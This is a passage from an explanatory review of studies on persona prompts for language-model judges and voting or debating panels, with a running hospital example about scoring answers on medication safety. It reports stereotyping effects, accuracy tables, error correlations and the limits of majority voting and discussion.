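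The models then wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as people from fifteen combinations of race and gender. The main measure of stereotyping was the number of marked words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in texts written as white people or as men. For example, "resilience" was typical of the Black personas, and "heritage" of several non-white groups. Surnames and the interview format each reduced the number of marked words on all five models, and they also made the texts more varied on most models.

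Explicit wording sometimes led models to write in another language when the person was Hispanic, even though every prompt was in English. This rarely happened with surnames. Rewording a prompt within the same format made no significant difference to how unevenly the models treated the groups.

Reducing stereotypes does not necessarily make an imitation more faithful. On the model that best matched real survey answers, using surnames brought the answers no closer to those of the group. The models also never judged anyone else's work, so the results support only the modest advice that, if a prompt has to include an identity, the interview format is a better starting point than "You are a Hispanic woman".

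The names of the hospital's judges also carry such a signal. Okafor is a Nigerian surname and Lindqvist a Swedish one, so the two judges differ in apparent origin as well as profession. Models can also misread a name. Some surnames that the researchers chose to signal Black Americans produced French residents instead, including a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris.

The simplest remedy is to leave names out of the prompt. The hospital can still label a column of scores "Okafor" afterwards so that staff can tell the judges apart. If the name must stay, perhaps because the role is a real person, the hospital can run the same role under several surnames and check that the scores vary no more than they do when it reruns the role under the same surname.

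The best place for the role is less clear. Yao put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, while *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* put it in the user's message. Neither compared the two positions.

### Picking a set

Suppose the hospital has hundreds of candidate roles but can run only five. In September 2026 *Breaking Homogeneity* proposed ways to choose them by the distances between their descriptions, again using an embedding model. Coverage selection picks five roles so that 90% of the pool lies within the smallest possible distance of at least one of them. (Coverage here refers to the pool of roles, not to the faults a panel finds.) Dispersion selection picks the five roles whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. If two roles were to be chosen from a pool of forty nurses, forty doctors and a beekeeper, coverage selection would take a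 nurse and a doctor, while dispersion selection would almost certainly include the beekeeper.

Selection can only choose roles already in the pool, so two further methods have a model write new ones. The first divides the space of possible descriptions into 1,024 cells and samples new roles so that every cell the model can reach gets an equal share. This raised the proportion of occupied cells from 62% to 96.5%. The second, an evolutionary method, picks roles that are far from their neighbours, gives a model written feedback on how isolated each one is, and asks for a rewrite. A rewritten role joins the pool if it is clearly more isolated than the original or among the most isolated quarter of the pool. Dispersion selection then takes five roles from the enlarged pool.

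The researchers tested the sets on a standard creativity task, in which Gemma 4 listed unusual uses for everyday objects such as a tin can. They measured the mean distance between the answers, much as Yao did, and the size of the region the answers enclose, which a few outliers can greatly enlarge.

| Roles in the prompt | Region enclosed | Mean distance | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 0.188 | 98.4% |
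| Random from the pool | 1.54 | 0.202 | 99.3% |
| Most dispersed in the pool | 1.96 | 0.202 | 98.6% |
| Evolved | 2.53 | 0.214 | 98.5% |
| Written for the task | 3.46 | 0.216 | 93.0% |
| Gibberish | 3.14 | 0.233 | 69.3% |

The evolved roles enlarged the region by 79%, the paper's headline figure, but raised the mean distance by only 14%. Dispersion selection beat a random draw on the size of the region and tied with it on mean distance. With the evolved roles, an AI judge's rating of how useful the answers were fell slightly, from 4.30 to about 4.08 out of 5.

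The gibberish roles are real descriptions with made-up words in place of the meaningful ones. They scored higher than the evolved roles on both measures of diversity, even though the researchers deleted the made-up words from the answers before measuring. But nearly a third of the answers were invalid.

The roles that a model wrote specifically for the task are the most interesting for a panel. Their descriptions were much more alike than those of the evolved roles, with a minimum separation of 13.4 against 24.4, but they produced answers that were at least as varied on both measures. Presumably a role related to the question gives the model more relevant material to draw on than one that is merely unlike the other roles. Such roles must be written anew for each task, and here they lowered validity by about five percentage points. Still, a hospital would probably do better with a pharmacist,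 a ward nurse and a carer than with the three most dissimilar people in a database. Eccentric roles may also make a judge less accurate.

### A large collection used for judging

Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2025), in *Personas with Attitudes*, used roles from a large collection called Persona Hub for a judging task. Persona Hub was built by showing models web pages and asking who would be likely to read, write or dislike them. Some of its roles are very specific, such as a project manager who doubts that containerisation is worth the cost. Not all of them are people, and one is a Brazilian spider, so it helps to read a sample before using a collection like this.

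Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, labelled 571 social media posts as toxic or not. Each model did this 1,000 times with a different role each time and 1,000 times with no role, at a temperature of 1. The researchers scored each run against labels that were each derived from six human ratings, using F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. For both models, the scores varied significantly more with roles than without.

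They then took the thirty highest-scoring roles, thirty from the middle and the thirty lowest-scoring, and ran each one thirty more times. The order came out almost the same, so chance variation between runs can't explain the roles' effects.

It is harder to say whether the roles produced different views, because two roles can get different F1 scores through severity alone, if one makes the model call nearly everything toxic and the other nearly nothing. The extra variation also didn't always improve agreement with the human label. Mistral's plain runs generally agreed with it better than its role runs did, while on Qwen the typical role run did slightly better than the typical plain one.

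Fröhling and colleagues read through the best and worst roles and found that attitudes seemed to matter more than demographics. On Mistral, the best roles tended to be appreciative or curious people, and the worst were competitive or opposed to something. On Qwen, the pattern was nearly the reverse, and sceptics and critics did best. A role that improves one model may therefore harm another, so a set of roles needs retesting whenever the model changes. In a separate test, the researchers inserted either "black" or "conservative" into otherwise neutral roles. The average ratings from the two versions differed by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale, although the ratings of a few posts differed by more than a point.

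They also checked whether roles with similar descriptions give similar ratings. They mostly do, but the correlations were small, which is a problem for choosing judges by the distance between their descriptions. Choosing them by their verdicts seems better. The hospital could run twenty candidate roles on answers that pharmacists have already marked, keep the ones that differ from the plain judge in repeatable ways and stay accurate, and then test the chosen set on fresh answers.

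### Two versions of Judge Okafor

The Okafor prompt has so far been a single sentence. Here it is with a biography:

> You are Judge Ngozi Okafor, aged 71, a retired appeals judge. Your mother was a midwife, and you grew up above a chemist's shop. You spent twenty years on medical negligence cases, where you became known for being patient with frightened witnesses and losing patience with experts who evaded questions. You sing in a choir, read the small print on everything, and worry about how your brother manages his tablets. Score each answer from 1 to 10 as guidance for a member of the public.

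The other version drops the name and the life story and names what to check:

> You are a retired appeals judge who spent twenty years on medical negligence cases. For each answer, first list every instruction a reader could act on, or write "none". Beside each instruction, name any harm that could come from following it exactly, and note whether the answer warns of it. Then name any reader the answer leaves without help. Only then score the answer from 1 to 10 as guidance for a member of the public.

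For answer D, the second prompt should make the model write down the eight-gram dose and name a harm it could cause. This can still fail if the model doesn't recognise the dose as dangerous, but the model can't easily skip the sentence that mentions it. With the biography, the model has to infer from the persona's dislike of evasive experts that answer E has a fault, and it has no particular reason to look at doses.

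Several findings favour the second version, though none settles the matter. Yao's results suggest that the words "retired appeals judge" alone give most of the biography's benefit, at least for range of opinion and on most models. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* gives a reason to drop the name "Ngozi Okafor", which signals a group that has nothing to do with warfarin. *Breaking Homogeneity* offers the nearest thing to evidence for tying a role to the work, because its roles were written for the task, but they still described people, and the task was to think of uses for tin cans. However, the biography did add some range on most of Yao's models, and its attitudes, such as impatience with evasion, are the kind of detail that seemed to affect Fröhling and colleagues' judges.

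None of the four studies compared a biography with a list of checks or counted the real faults that either finds. The hospital can compare them itself using five prompts: the plain judge, the plain judge with the checks, the one-sentence occupation, the occupation with the checks, and the biography. Each prompt should get the same number of runs. Whoever writes the checks should write them before reading the answers, since it is easy to write a check for a fault one has already seen. If the plain judge with the checks finds as many real faults as the retired appeals judge with the same checks, the hospital can remove the role from the prompt and keep the checks.

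## Whether separate votes from different roles are more accurate

Roles could make the hospital's verdicts more accurate in two ways. The pharmacist role might improve a single judge, or a vote among several roles might be more accurate than any one of them. Researchers have tested both ideas on questions with known answers, using judges that vote without seeing one another's verdicts.

### One judge in one role

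A judge with no reference answer can catch the eight grams in D only if the model knows the correct limit and uses it. A test of whether expert roles help models answer hard questions is therefore relevant to judging too. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Google, all now old, on 198 doctoral-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

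The expert roles began "You are a world-class expert in" and named a field. On GPQA Diamond, none of them reliably improved any model, even when the field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, they did not significantly improve five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better in all five expert roles, with a gain of 8.9 percentage points as an engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve in the same way, so Basil and colleagues suspect the effect is peculiar to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

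Roles with little knowledge affected scores more, mostly by lowering them. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini scored worse in the role of a layperson, a young child or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points, but one odd result among dozens of comparisons is not very surprising.

A model can evidently play someone who knows less than it does, but telling it that it is an expert adds little, perhaps because its training already favours correct answers. The standing instructions in this experiment also called the model "a very intelligent assistant", even in the baseline. This made it harder for the expert roles to show an improvement than if the baseline had contained no praise.

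A model given a mismatched role can also decline to vote. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in 10.6 of 25 runs on average, usually citing a lack of expertise. A model in the role of a retired appeals judge might likewise decline a question about drug doses, so the hospital would have to decide beforehand how to count refusals.

Laddha and colleagues tested roles on five small open models acting as judges. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and classified the solution as correct or incorrect. It did this with no role and in six roles: the strict reviewer, the lenient teacher, and four others labelled industry, logic, safety and helpfulness. The judge either gave only a one-word verdict or reasoned at length first. Each figure below is the percentage of correct verdicts out of 64,824.

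| Judge | No role | Worst role | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, one word | 89.51 | 89.32 (safety) | 89.40 (lenient) |
| Phi-4, one word | 89.55 | 89.33 (lenient) | 89.88 (logic) |
| Qwen3-4B, one word | 87.56 | 88.35 (industry) | 89.74 (logic) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, one word | 86.79 | 76.59 (lenient) | 87.08 (logic) |
| Phi-4-mini, one word | 88.22 | 86.69 (helpfulness) | 87.75 (safety) |
| Phi-4-mini, long reasoning | 87.61 | 75.70 (strict) | 87.44 (helpfulness) |

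The role made little difference to the accuracy of the two best judges. The gap between the best and worst role was 0.55 points for Phi-4 and 0.08 points for Qwen3-14B, where it amounts to about 50 verdicts out of nearly 65,000. The simplest explanation is that a judge that is sure of the answer gives the same verdict in every role, although equally accurate roles could in principle make different mistakes. The prompt includes the reference answer, so many of these verdicts only require comparing two answers, which leaves little for a role to influence. A panel of six such roles would mostly agree.

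The roles did change the weaker judges' accuracy, and the largest changes were losses. The lenient role lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 points. Its prompt calls for partial credit, which a right-or-wrong verdict cannot express, and Laddha and colleagues think the model began accepting any reasonable attempt. The strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reasoned at length, apparently because its reasoning led it to reject correct solutions. Both losses look like changes in severity, which a yes-or-no verdict turns into errors.

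All six roles improved the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, and it is the only judge whose results seem to support using roles. But the strict and lenient roles both helped, even though their instructions are opposites. On Phi-4-mini, all six roles lowered the accuracy of one-word verdicts. Something the six prompts had in common may have mattered more than their individual instructions, and testing an irrelevant role like Ms Berg's would be a good way to find out.

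Long reasoning had no consistent effect either. It widened the gap between the best and worst role on three of the five models and narrowed it on the other two.

These results apply to right-or-wrong verdicts with a reference answer, whereas the hospital's judges score from 1 to 10 without one. Laddha and colleagues found that the two tasks draw on different abilities. Phi-4 was the best of sixteen judges at right-or-wrong verdicts but only ninth at scoring conversations, so its scores may not be as steady as its verdicts. The hospital could turn part of its task into an easier right-or-wrong question by giving the judges the four-gram limit and asking whether each answer stays within it. A competent judge should then catch answer D, with or without an assigned role.

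### A vote of thirty-one roles

A role that leaves average accuracy unchanged could still be useful in a vote. Basil and colleagues found that changing the prompt can sharply raise or lower accuracy on individual questions even when the overall score barely changes. If two roles fail on different questions, combining their votes could help.

The largest test of this idea is *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026). Models read a story and chose which of two others was more similar to it. The researchers wrote 31 roles for the models. Eighteen were practitioners with a way of analysing texts, such as a postcolonial critic or a computational narratologist. Thirteen were lay people, including a taxi driver, a pirate and a football player who is not sure why he got the task. Each role voted once per item on each of three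 open models.

On the 200 items used for development, a majority vote of all 31 roles beat the average single role on every model:

| Model | Average single role | Vote of 31 roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 69.1% | 74.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 57.0% | 60.8% |

Pooling all 93 votes gave 75.8%, which is 1.3 points, or about three items, above the vote on Gemma alone.

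But a vote of 31 plain runs, or of 31 paraphrases of the plain instructions, might have risen as far.

On Qwen3, at least one of the 31 roles was right on 99.1% of the items. This is little evidence that the roles had knowledge the vote missed, because there were only two options and 31 coin tosses would almost always include a right answer. On 15.5% of the items, fewer than ten of the 31 roles were right. Adding more roles of the same kind would only increase the majority for the wrong answer on those items.

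In general, a majority vote over repeated runs of one model strengthens whatever answer the model already tends to give. If the model is right in 60% of its runs on an item, a large vote will nearly always get that item right, and if it is right in 40%, a large vote will nearly always get it wrong. Plain reruns can therefore remove occasional errors but cannot correct an error the model makes most of the time. To do better, a role has to move the model towards the right answer on items it usually gets wrong, without making it usually wrong on as many others.

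The practitioners came slightly closer to this than the lay people. Individually, they were 0.7 points less accurate, but their errors were less correlated (0.388, against 0.461 for the lay people). By the formula for the effective number of votes, thirteen practitioners count as 2.3 votes and thirteen lay people as 2.0. In actual votes, random groups of thirteen practitioners averaged 75.8% and the thirteen lay people scored 75.3%. That half-point difference is one item in 200, and on Gemma the lay people were ahead. The lower error correlation is a reason to try roles with distinct methods, but the practitioners' advantage in group accuracy is too small to rely on.

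When a role was used alone, literary expertise did not help much. Averaged over the three models, the tour guide scored highest, at 67.7%. The football player scored 67.0%, ahead of the literary critic at 66.6%, and the feminist literary critic scored lowest, at 63.6%.

Upravitelev and colleagues looked into that last result and found that, across all the roles, certain words in a judge's explanation went with less accurate verdicts. For instance, verdicts were right 42% of the time when the explanation included "gender roles" and 66% when it didn't. Judges may use such words when they focus on something irrelevant to the official answer, or when they reach a sound reading that the answer key leaves out. The stories that invite those words may also be harder for every judge. A role that makes a model read a story differently improves accuracy on a test like this only if the new reading agrees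 with the key.

They also searched all of the roughly 7.9 million possible groups of eight roles for the best one. The best group scored 82.0% on the development items, even with a procedure meant to guard against overfitting, but 70.5% on 400 new items. A simple majority vote of all the roles got just one fewer of the new items right, scoring 70.25%. If the hospital picks its roles by their results on a few dozen marked answers, it will mostly be choosing roles that happened to do well on those answers.

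### Changing the prompt and changing the model

A hospital with a fixed number of runs could also divide them among different models. This added almost no accuracy among the strong small judges that Laddha and colleagues tested. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than Phi-4 alone. A program decided which solutions were correct and could occasionally be wrong, so some of the remaining errors that the judges appear to share may be mistakes in the answer key.

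Scarinci and colleagues found more room for improvement when they checked shop data, where two prompts on one model shared more of their errors than two different models did. That comparison is a useful guide to how much a new prompt adds, but it can't isolate the effect of a role, because only one of the three prompts assigned a role and that prompt also included systematic guidelines. Of the other two, one gave direct instructions and the other was more formally structured and contained examples.

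The lower error correlation among the story roles also does not show that roles diversify a panel better than other prompt changes. Any randomness in a judge's verdicts weakens the correlation between its errors and those of other judges, and between its own errors on repeated runs. Error correlations from different tasks are so hard to compare unless each study also measures how well a judge's errors correlate between runs.

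In the shop data, adding prompts still helped when the panel already had seven models. Accuracy rose from 93.2% with one prompt on all seven models to 95.2% with all three prompts, about the same gain as going from one prompt to three on a single model. The larger panel used three times as many runs, but Scarinci and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.1, where rerunning the same prompt would have changed few verdicts. It is not known whether reruns at a higher temperature would have done as well.

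Evidence from web design is much less favourable. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and counts which version leads more of them to buy or sign up. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested whether a model could pick the winner from screenshots of the two pages. Dooskin's company sells a product that does this, and the results are easier to believe because they mostly count against it.

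The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match the real outcome, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how often the judge and the outcomes favour each version. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On 330 tests, a panel of 16 to 20 votes from Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.14. On the tests with a statistically significant winner, it reached 0.11, with a margin of error that includes zero.

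Mixing models or prompts within the panel barely changed the result. Dooskin replaced half of the votes with votes from a larger model, or with votes from the same model under a rewritten prompt. When a verdict had to be unanimous, the panel's kappa was 0.31 with one model and 0.34 with two, a difference well within the noise.

The reason is that the panels held largely the same opinions. The two prompts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88 and the two models at 0.74, while each agreed with the real outcomes at only about 0.2. On the 36 tests where both prompts produced a unanimous panel, the two panels chose the same version every time. Sixteen votes were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.6 independent ones. Dooskin based this count on how alike the votes were, not on shared errors, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 2.6 for the 21 judges in the shop data.

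The rewritten prompt did not assign a role. Persona prompts appear only in Dooskin's log of experiments, in a batch of nine, none of which helped.

Fifteen human practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing judged 50 of the pairs and did no better. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53 and with the outcomes at −0.03, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. Dooskin attributes this to people and models having learned the same folk wisdom about what makes a good page. Two screenshots probably don't contain enough information to predict the outcome, and if so, no choice of roles can supply it.

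### When agreement is a sign of accuracy

Users often treat a unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, and in the shop data this worked well. When all 21 judges agreed with the existing label, an expert who checked 100 of these cases found nothing to correct. When fewer than half of the judges backed the winning label, the panel was right only 65.1% of the time. The spread of votes was therefore a good guide to which cases a person should check.

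In the web-page study it failed badly. Dooskin ran the panel on 109 further tests, and it was unanimous on 33. It was right on 25 of these, or 75.8%, which sounds respectable. But version B had won 31 of the 33, so someone who always answered B would have scored 93.9%. The panel chose A six times, wrongly each time, and missed both of A's real wins. Chance agreement was therefore

$$p_e = \frac{27 \times 31 + 6 \times 2}{33^2} = 0.780$$

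and kappa was $(0.758 - 0.780)/(1 - 0.780) = -0.10$. This is a small sample, too small to show that unanimous verdicts are worthless in general. Still, the panel was highly consistent. An earlier run had also given verdicts on 31 of the cases, and the two runs agreed on all 31.

The likely difference between the two tasks is whether a judge can look up the answer. A product description usually states the colour of a laptop stand, so a judge that disagrees with the others has probably misread it. A screenshot does not show which page sold more, so the judges rely on the same beliefs and agree for that reason. The warfarin answers raise both kinds of question. A judge can check the dose in D against a reference, but not whether a worried relative will follow the advice. If Okafor, Lindqvist and the plain judge all agree on the second question, the hospital has learned little more than it would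 have from one of them.

### Testing the judge before adding votes

It makes sense to find out how good the plain judge is before using a panel. On some tasks, even the strongest models are poor judges. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked nineteen models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The labels came from experienced researchers who had scored the proposals, discussed them with a partner and reported strong confidence.

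In August 2026 the best model in the main comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. The worst matched 41%, and most models scored within the range expected from guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

Baig and colleagues estimated that human experts agreed with the labels 77% of the time. They compared each label with the scores of other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. Agreement was 83% on pairs that another researcher had scored in full, but there were only 50 of these. Both figures apply to clear cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

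A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither side a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. Fable 5's results give some support to the objection about the models, since it scored 48% at its low reasoning setting and 60% at its highest.

Voting could not easily close the gap. If judges were right on 60% of pairs and their errors were independent, a majority vote would need thirteen judges to reach 77%. At the error correlation of 0.53 that Scarinci and colleagues measured between prompts on one model, even an unlimited number of prompts is equivalent to fewer than two independent votes. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. For example, three independent judges who are each right 45% of the time produce a correct majority only 43% of the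 time.

Baig and colleagues compared two role prompts. The one used for the main results told the model to predict the taste of a particular researcher, described only in general terms as a member of the group of raters. The other told the model that it was an expert research mentor and asked for its own judgement. Fable 5 scored 60% with both. With the mentor prompt, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. Across all nineteen models, about as many gained as lost. The margins of error were ten points, so even the rise for Opus 5 could be chance. Each prompt was scored separately, so the comparison also doesn't show how accurate a vote among several roles would be.

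Changes to the task made a clearer difference for some models. Fable 5 scored 46% when it saw neither the researchers' marking guide nor any examples of their judgements, and 60% when it saw the guide. Opus 4.8's score rose from 40% to 55%.

The models also made a recurring mistake that no choice of role addressed. In some pairs, both proposals responded to the same question. The guide told raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did. On these 18 pairs, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time when it was shown the question and 47% when it was not. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points across five leading models. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the method is easy to copy. The hospital can read the plain judge's explanations for its wrong answers, look for a recurring reason, and change the instructions or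 the material before adding a second judge.

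## Discussion between roles and the rule that combines their verdicts

In those tests, the judges voted without reading one another's verdicts, and such a vote can miss a problem that one judge has noticed. Suppose the hospital asks its three judges whether answer D is safe to publish. The plain judge and Okafor say yes. Lindqvist says no, because of the eight grams of paracetamol. D passes by two votes to one because the vote counts only verdicts, not reasons. If the other two judges had read Lindqvist's reason, they might have changed their verdicts.

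A discussion adds that step:

1. Each judge reads the question and the answer and writes a verdict with reasons.
2. A program pastes the other judges' verdicts and reasons into each judge's prompt.
3. The model runs again on each of the longer prompts, and each run keeps or revises its verdict.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a rule turns the final verdicts into one.

Only the text in the prompts carries over from one round to the next. If Okafor changes sides, the same model, with the same role and a longer prompt, has produced a different verdict. Discussion can spread a fact that only one run produced, but it can't add a fact that no run produced. It can also spread a mistake, or lead Lindqvist to drop a correct objection because two other judges saw no problem. The hospital therefore needs to know whether discussion helps more often than it hurts, and whether using the extra runs as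 independent votes would have helped as much.

### ChatEval's eighty questions

Chan and colleagues built ChatEval around this procedure in 2023. All its judges shared one prompt template, with a slot for a role description and another for the discussion so far. In the standard set-up, two roles responded in turn, twice each, so the second role's prompt contained the first role's response from the start. The system combined verdicts by majority vote for comparisons and by averaging for scores.

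The main test had 80 open-ended questions, each with replies from two chatbots, and the majority verdict of three people counted as correct. Discussion raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 53.8% for a single judge to 60.0%, a gain of five questions, and GPT-4's from 61.3% to 63.8%, a gain of two. Individually, the three people scored between 68.8% and 76.3%.

Chan and colleagues then gave both ChatGPT judges the same role, which described them only as annotators. Accuracy was 53.8%, the same as the single judge's. Agreement with the human verdicts, corrected for chance, was 0.25 with the shared role, 0.27 for the single judge and 0.33 with two different roles. They concluded that different roles are essential to this kind of discussion.

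The control was sensible because both versions had the same number of runs, but it used only ChatGPT, and the conclusion rests on the same five items. Chan and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, so two judges with the same prompt were unlikely to differ much. The roles may have helped only by making the two runs different, which a paraphrased prompt or a higher temperature could also have done.

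Other results from the same 80 questions vary by similar amounts. Three roles speaking in turn scored 60.0% in one test and 62.5% in another. When the roles spoke simultaneously, they scored 55%, which is one more correct answer than the single judge. Adding a fifth role lowered accuracy, and extra turns did not clearly improve it.

On another task, scoring replies in 60 conversations, discussion moved GPT-4's scores closer to people's scores for some qualities and further away for others. The rank correlation with people's scores rose from 0.532 to 0.630 for naturalness but fell from 0.774 to 0.722 for groundedness.

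### Discussion against independent answers

ChatEval's single judge ran once, while its discussions took four turns, so the comparison lacks a control that uses the same compute for several independent votes. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng included one in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, a September 2026 study of 23 small open models. Three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers, revised twice and voted, producing nine answers in total. The control was a majority vote over nine independent answers. In some discussions, each copy had a role.

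| Questions | One answer | Discussion, no roles | Nine independent answers | Discussion, varied roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |

Discussion without roles was clearly better than one answer. Compared with nine independent answers, it was indistinguishable on the first two sets and 2.3 points worse on the third. It also took 1.6 times as long, and it processed 3.4 times as much text because each copy had to reread the others' answers in every round.

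These copies had identical prompts but still did better than a single answer, which ChatEval's identical judges did not. Their temperatures ranged from 0.5 to just under 1, so their first answers could differ. The tasks also differed from ChatEval's, but the result fits the suspicion that ordinary randomness can have the same effect as ChatEval's roles.

Discussion corrected more errors than it introduced. Copies changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test on ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed level through five rounds. However, voting over independent answers worked as well as discussion for the same number of runs.

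Adding roles made the discussions less accurate. The roles came from a list of fifty deliberately eccentric reasoning styles, including a Zen master who communicates in koans. To measure how varied a trio was, Ferreira and colleagues turned each role description into a vector using the model's own internal representation, put the cosine similarities into a table $S$, and took its determinant. If every pair of roles in a trio has the same similarity $s$, the determinant is

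$$\det(S) = (1-s)^2(1+2s)$$

The value is 1 for unrelated roles, 0.5 at $s = 0.5$ and 0.028 at $s = 0.9$. Eleven trios were run for each model, ranging from the most alike to the most varied.

Trios of near-identical roles did worst, losing 4.3 points on mathematics, 4.2 on academic knowledge and 7.3 on common sense compared with a discussion without roles. Trios with the most varied roles lost 2.7, 1.3 and 4.4. Yet the distance between a trio's role descriptions had almost no relation to how often its first answers disagreed, with an average correlation of −0.01.

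Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing any role uses up some of a small model's capacity, and near-identical roles also add the same bias to all three answers, so a vote can't cancel it. The second half of this explanation doesn't quite fit the unchanged rate of disagreement, since biases that differ between roles should normally produce more disagreement. The length of a role description explained less than 9% of the variation in how much it hurt performance, so longer prompts are not the main reason.

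This is good evidence against giving small models eccentric roles, but the hospital's panel differs in several ways. The models mostly solved problems with fixed answers rather than judging someone else's work, and nobody had chosen the roles to suit the task. The loss also shrank as models became more capable. On Llama 4 Scout, the largest model, discussions between varied roles beat nine independent answers by 87% to 83% on academic knowledge and by 91% to 89% on common sense. These results come from one model and 100 questions per task, so the advantage may be chance. The results for judging are no more encouraging, since every debate that Laddha and colleagues set up scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its strongest member working alone.

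Anyone running such a comparison should also check for empty replies. A long discussion can fill the space a model has for its prompt and reply, leaving no room for an answer, and the scorer then marks the missing answer wrong. This happened to five of the 23 models. In one comparison, it made discussion look 1.84 points worse than independent answers. The gap fell to 0.06 points after Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected tests with more space.

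### A sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, July 2026) tested roles that did suit the task. The judges decided whether a passage of evidence supported a claim. A sceptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked quantities, names and whether the evidence covered every part of the claim. All three were the same model, GPT-5.5 Chat. They judged separately, read one another's arguments, and judged again.

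Across six datasets, the errors of the sceptic and the advocate correlated at 0.516, those of the sceptic and the domain expert at 0.645, and those of the advocate and the domain expert at 0.858. The average is 0.673, so the three roles are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. The correlation could come from the shared model, the shared evidence or the discussion, and these figures don't distinguish between those causes.

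The sceptic was the most distinct role, but not on every dataset. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, its errors correlated at only 0.288 with the advocate's, while the advocate's and the domain expert's correlated at 0.927. On a harder set that joined four such claims into one, the sceptic's and the advocate's errors correlated at 0.983, and the panel was worth barely more than one vote. The domain expert added little to the advocate on any dataset, even though its job sounds different. Lindqvist could be similarly redundant in the hospital's panel if the plain judge already checks doses.

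The second round rarely brought in new arguments. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything the panel had written in the first round, and the median was 0.068 on a scale where 0 means no difference. The order of speaking changed accuracy by 8 points on scientific claims and by 1.6 to 4 points on the other datasets. Whichever role spoke first tended to move the panel towards its preferred verdict, so a sceptic who spoke first made rejection more likely. The hospital should therefore rotate the order, or give every judge the others' first verdicts in a random order.

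Ji then tested whether better wording would help, using a model to rewrite the role prompts based on the panel's failures. This produced seven alternatives. On 120 new items, the original set scored 53.3% and the best alternative, which used a rewritten sceptic prompt, scored 59.2%. The gain came from seven items on which the original panel had abstained, which counted as an error, so the rewrite mostly made the panel abstain less often. The gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of alternatives tested, although a second set of 120 items showed a similar gain.

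The original and all seven alternatives were wrong on the same 49 items. In 40 of these, the panel rejected a claim that the evidence supported. Combining the alternatives couldn't have helped, because the best one was right on every item that any of the others got right.

None of this shows whether the discussion improved on a single judge. Depending on the dataset, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above Ji's single judge to 4.4 points below it, but the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge, the panel went from 8.5 points ahead to 1.3 points behind. The error correlations and the 49 persistent failures are more useful because they come from the panel alone.

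### How discussion spreads mistakes

Discussion may also make a judge more sensitive to things that should not affect its verdict. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two answers, exchange views with a critic whose prompt encouraged disagreement, and then give the final verdict. They repeated the process with one irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the answers, lengthening one of them, or adding a claim that most people preferred one. In a fourth test, the judge first reasoned through the question. They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

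Verdicts became less consistent after the first exchange with a critic for every pair of models and all four kinds of change, and further exchanges did not restore consistency. On MT-Bench, for example, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict after a swap in 82.1% of cases without a critic, 71.5% after one exchange with a critic running on the same model, and 71.7% after three.

There was no rerun with nothing changed for comparison, so some of the fall could be ordinary instability, which longer exchanges may increase. But the critic's own bias also mattered. Ma and colleagues tested a critic whose model they had modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. After three exchanges with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers were swapped was 83.1%, compared with 64.8% with an ordinary GPT-4o-mini as critic and 79.3% with no critic. A pharmacist role doesn't remove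 the model's bias in this way, so a critic that differs only in its role would probably behave more like the ordinary one.

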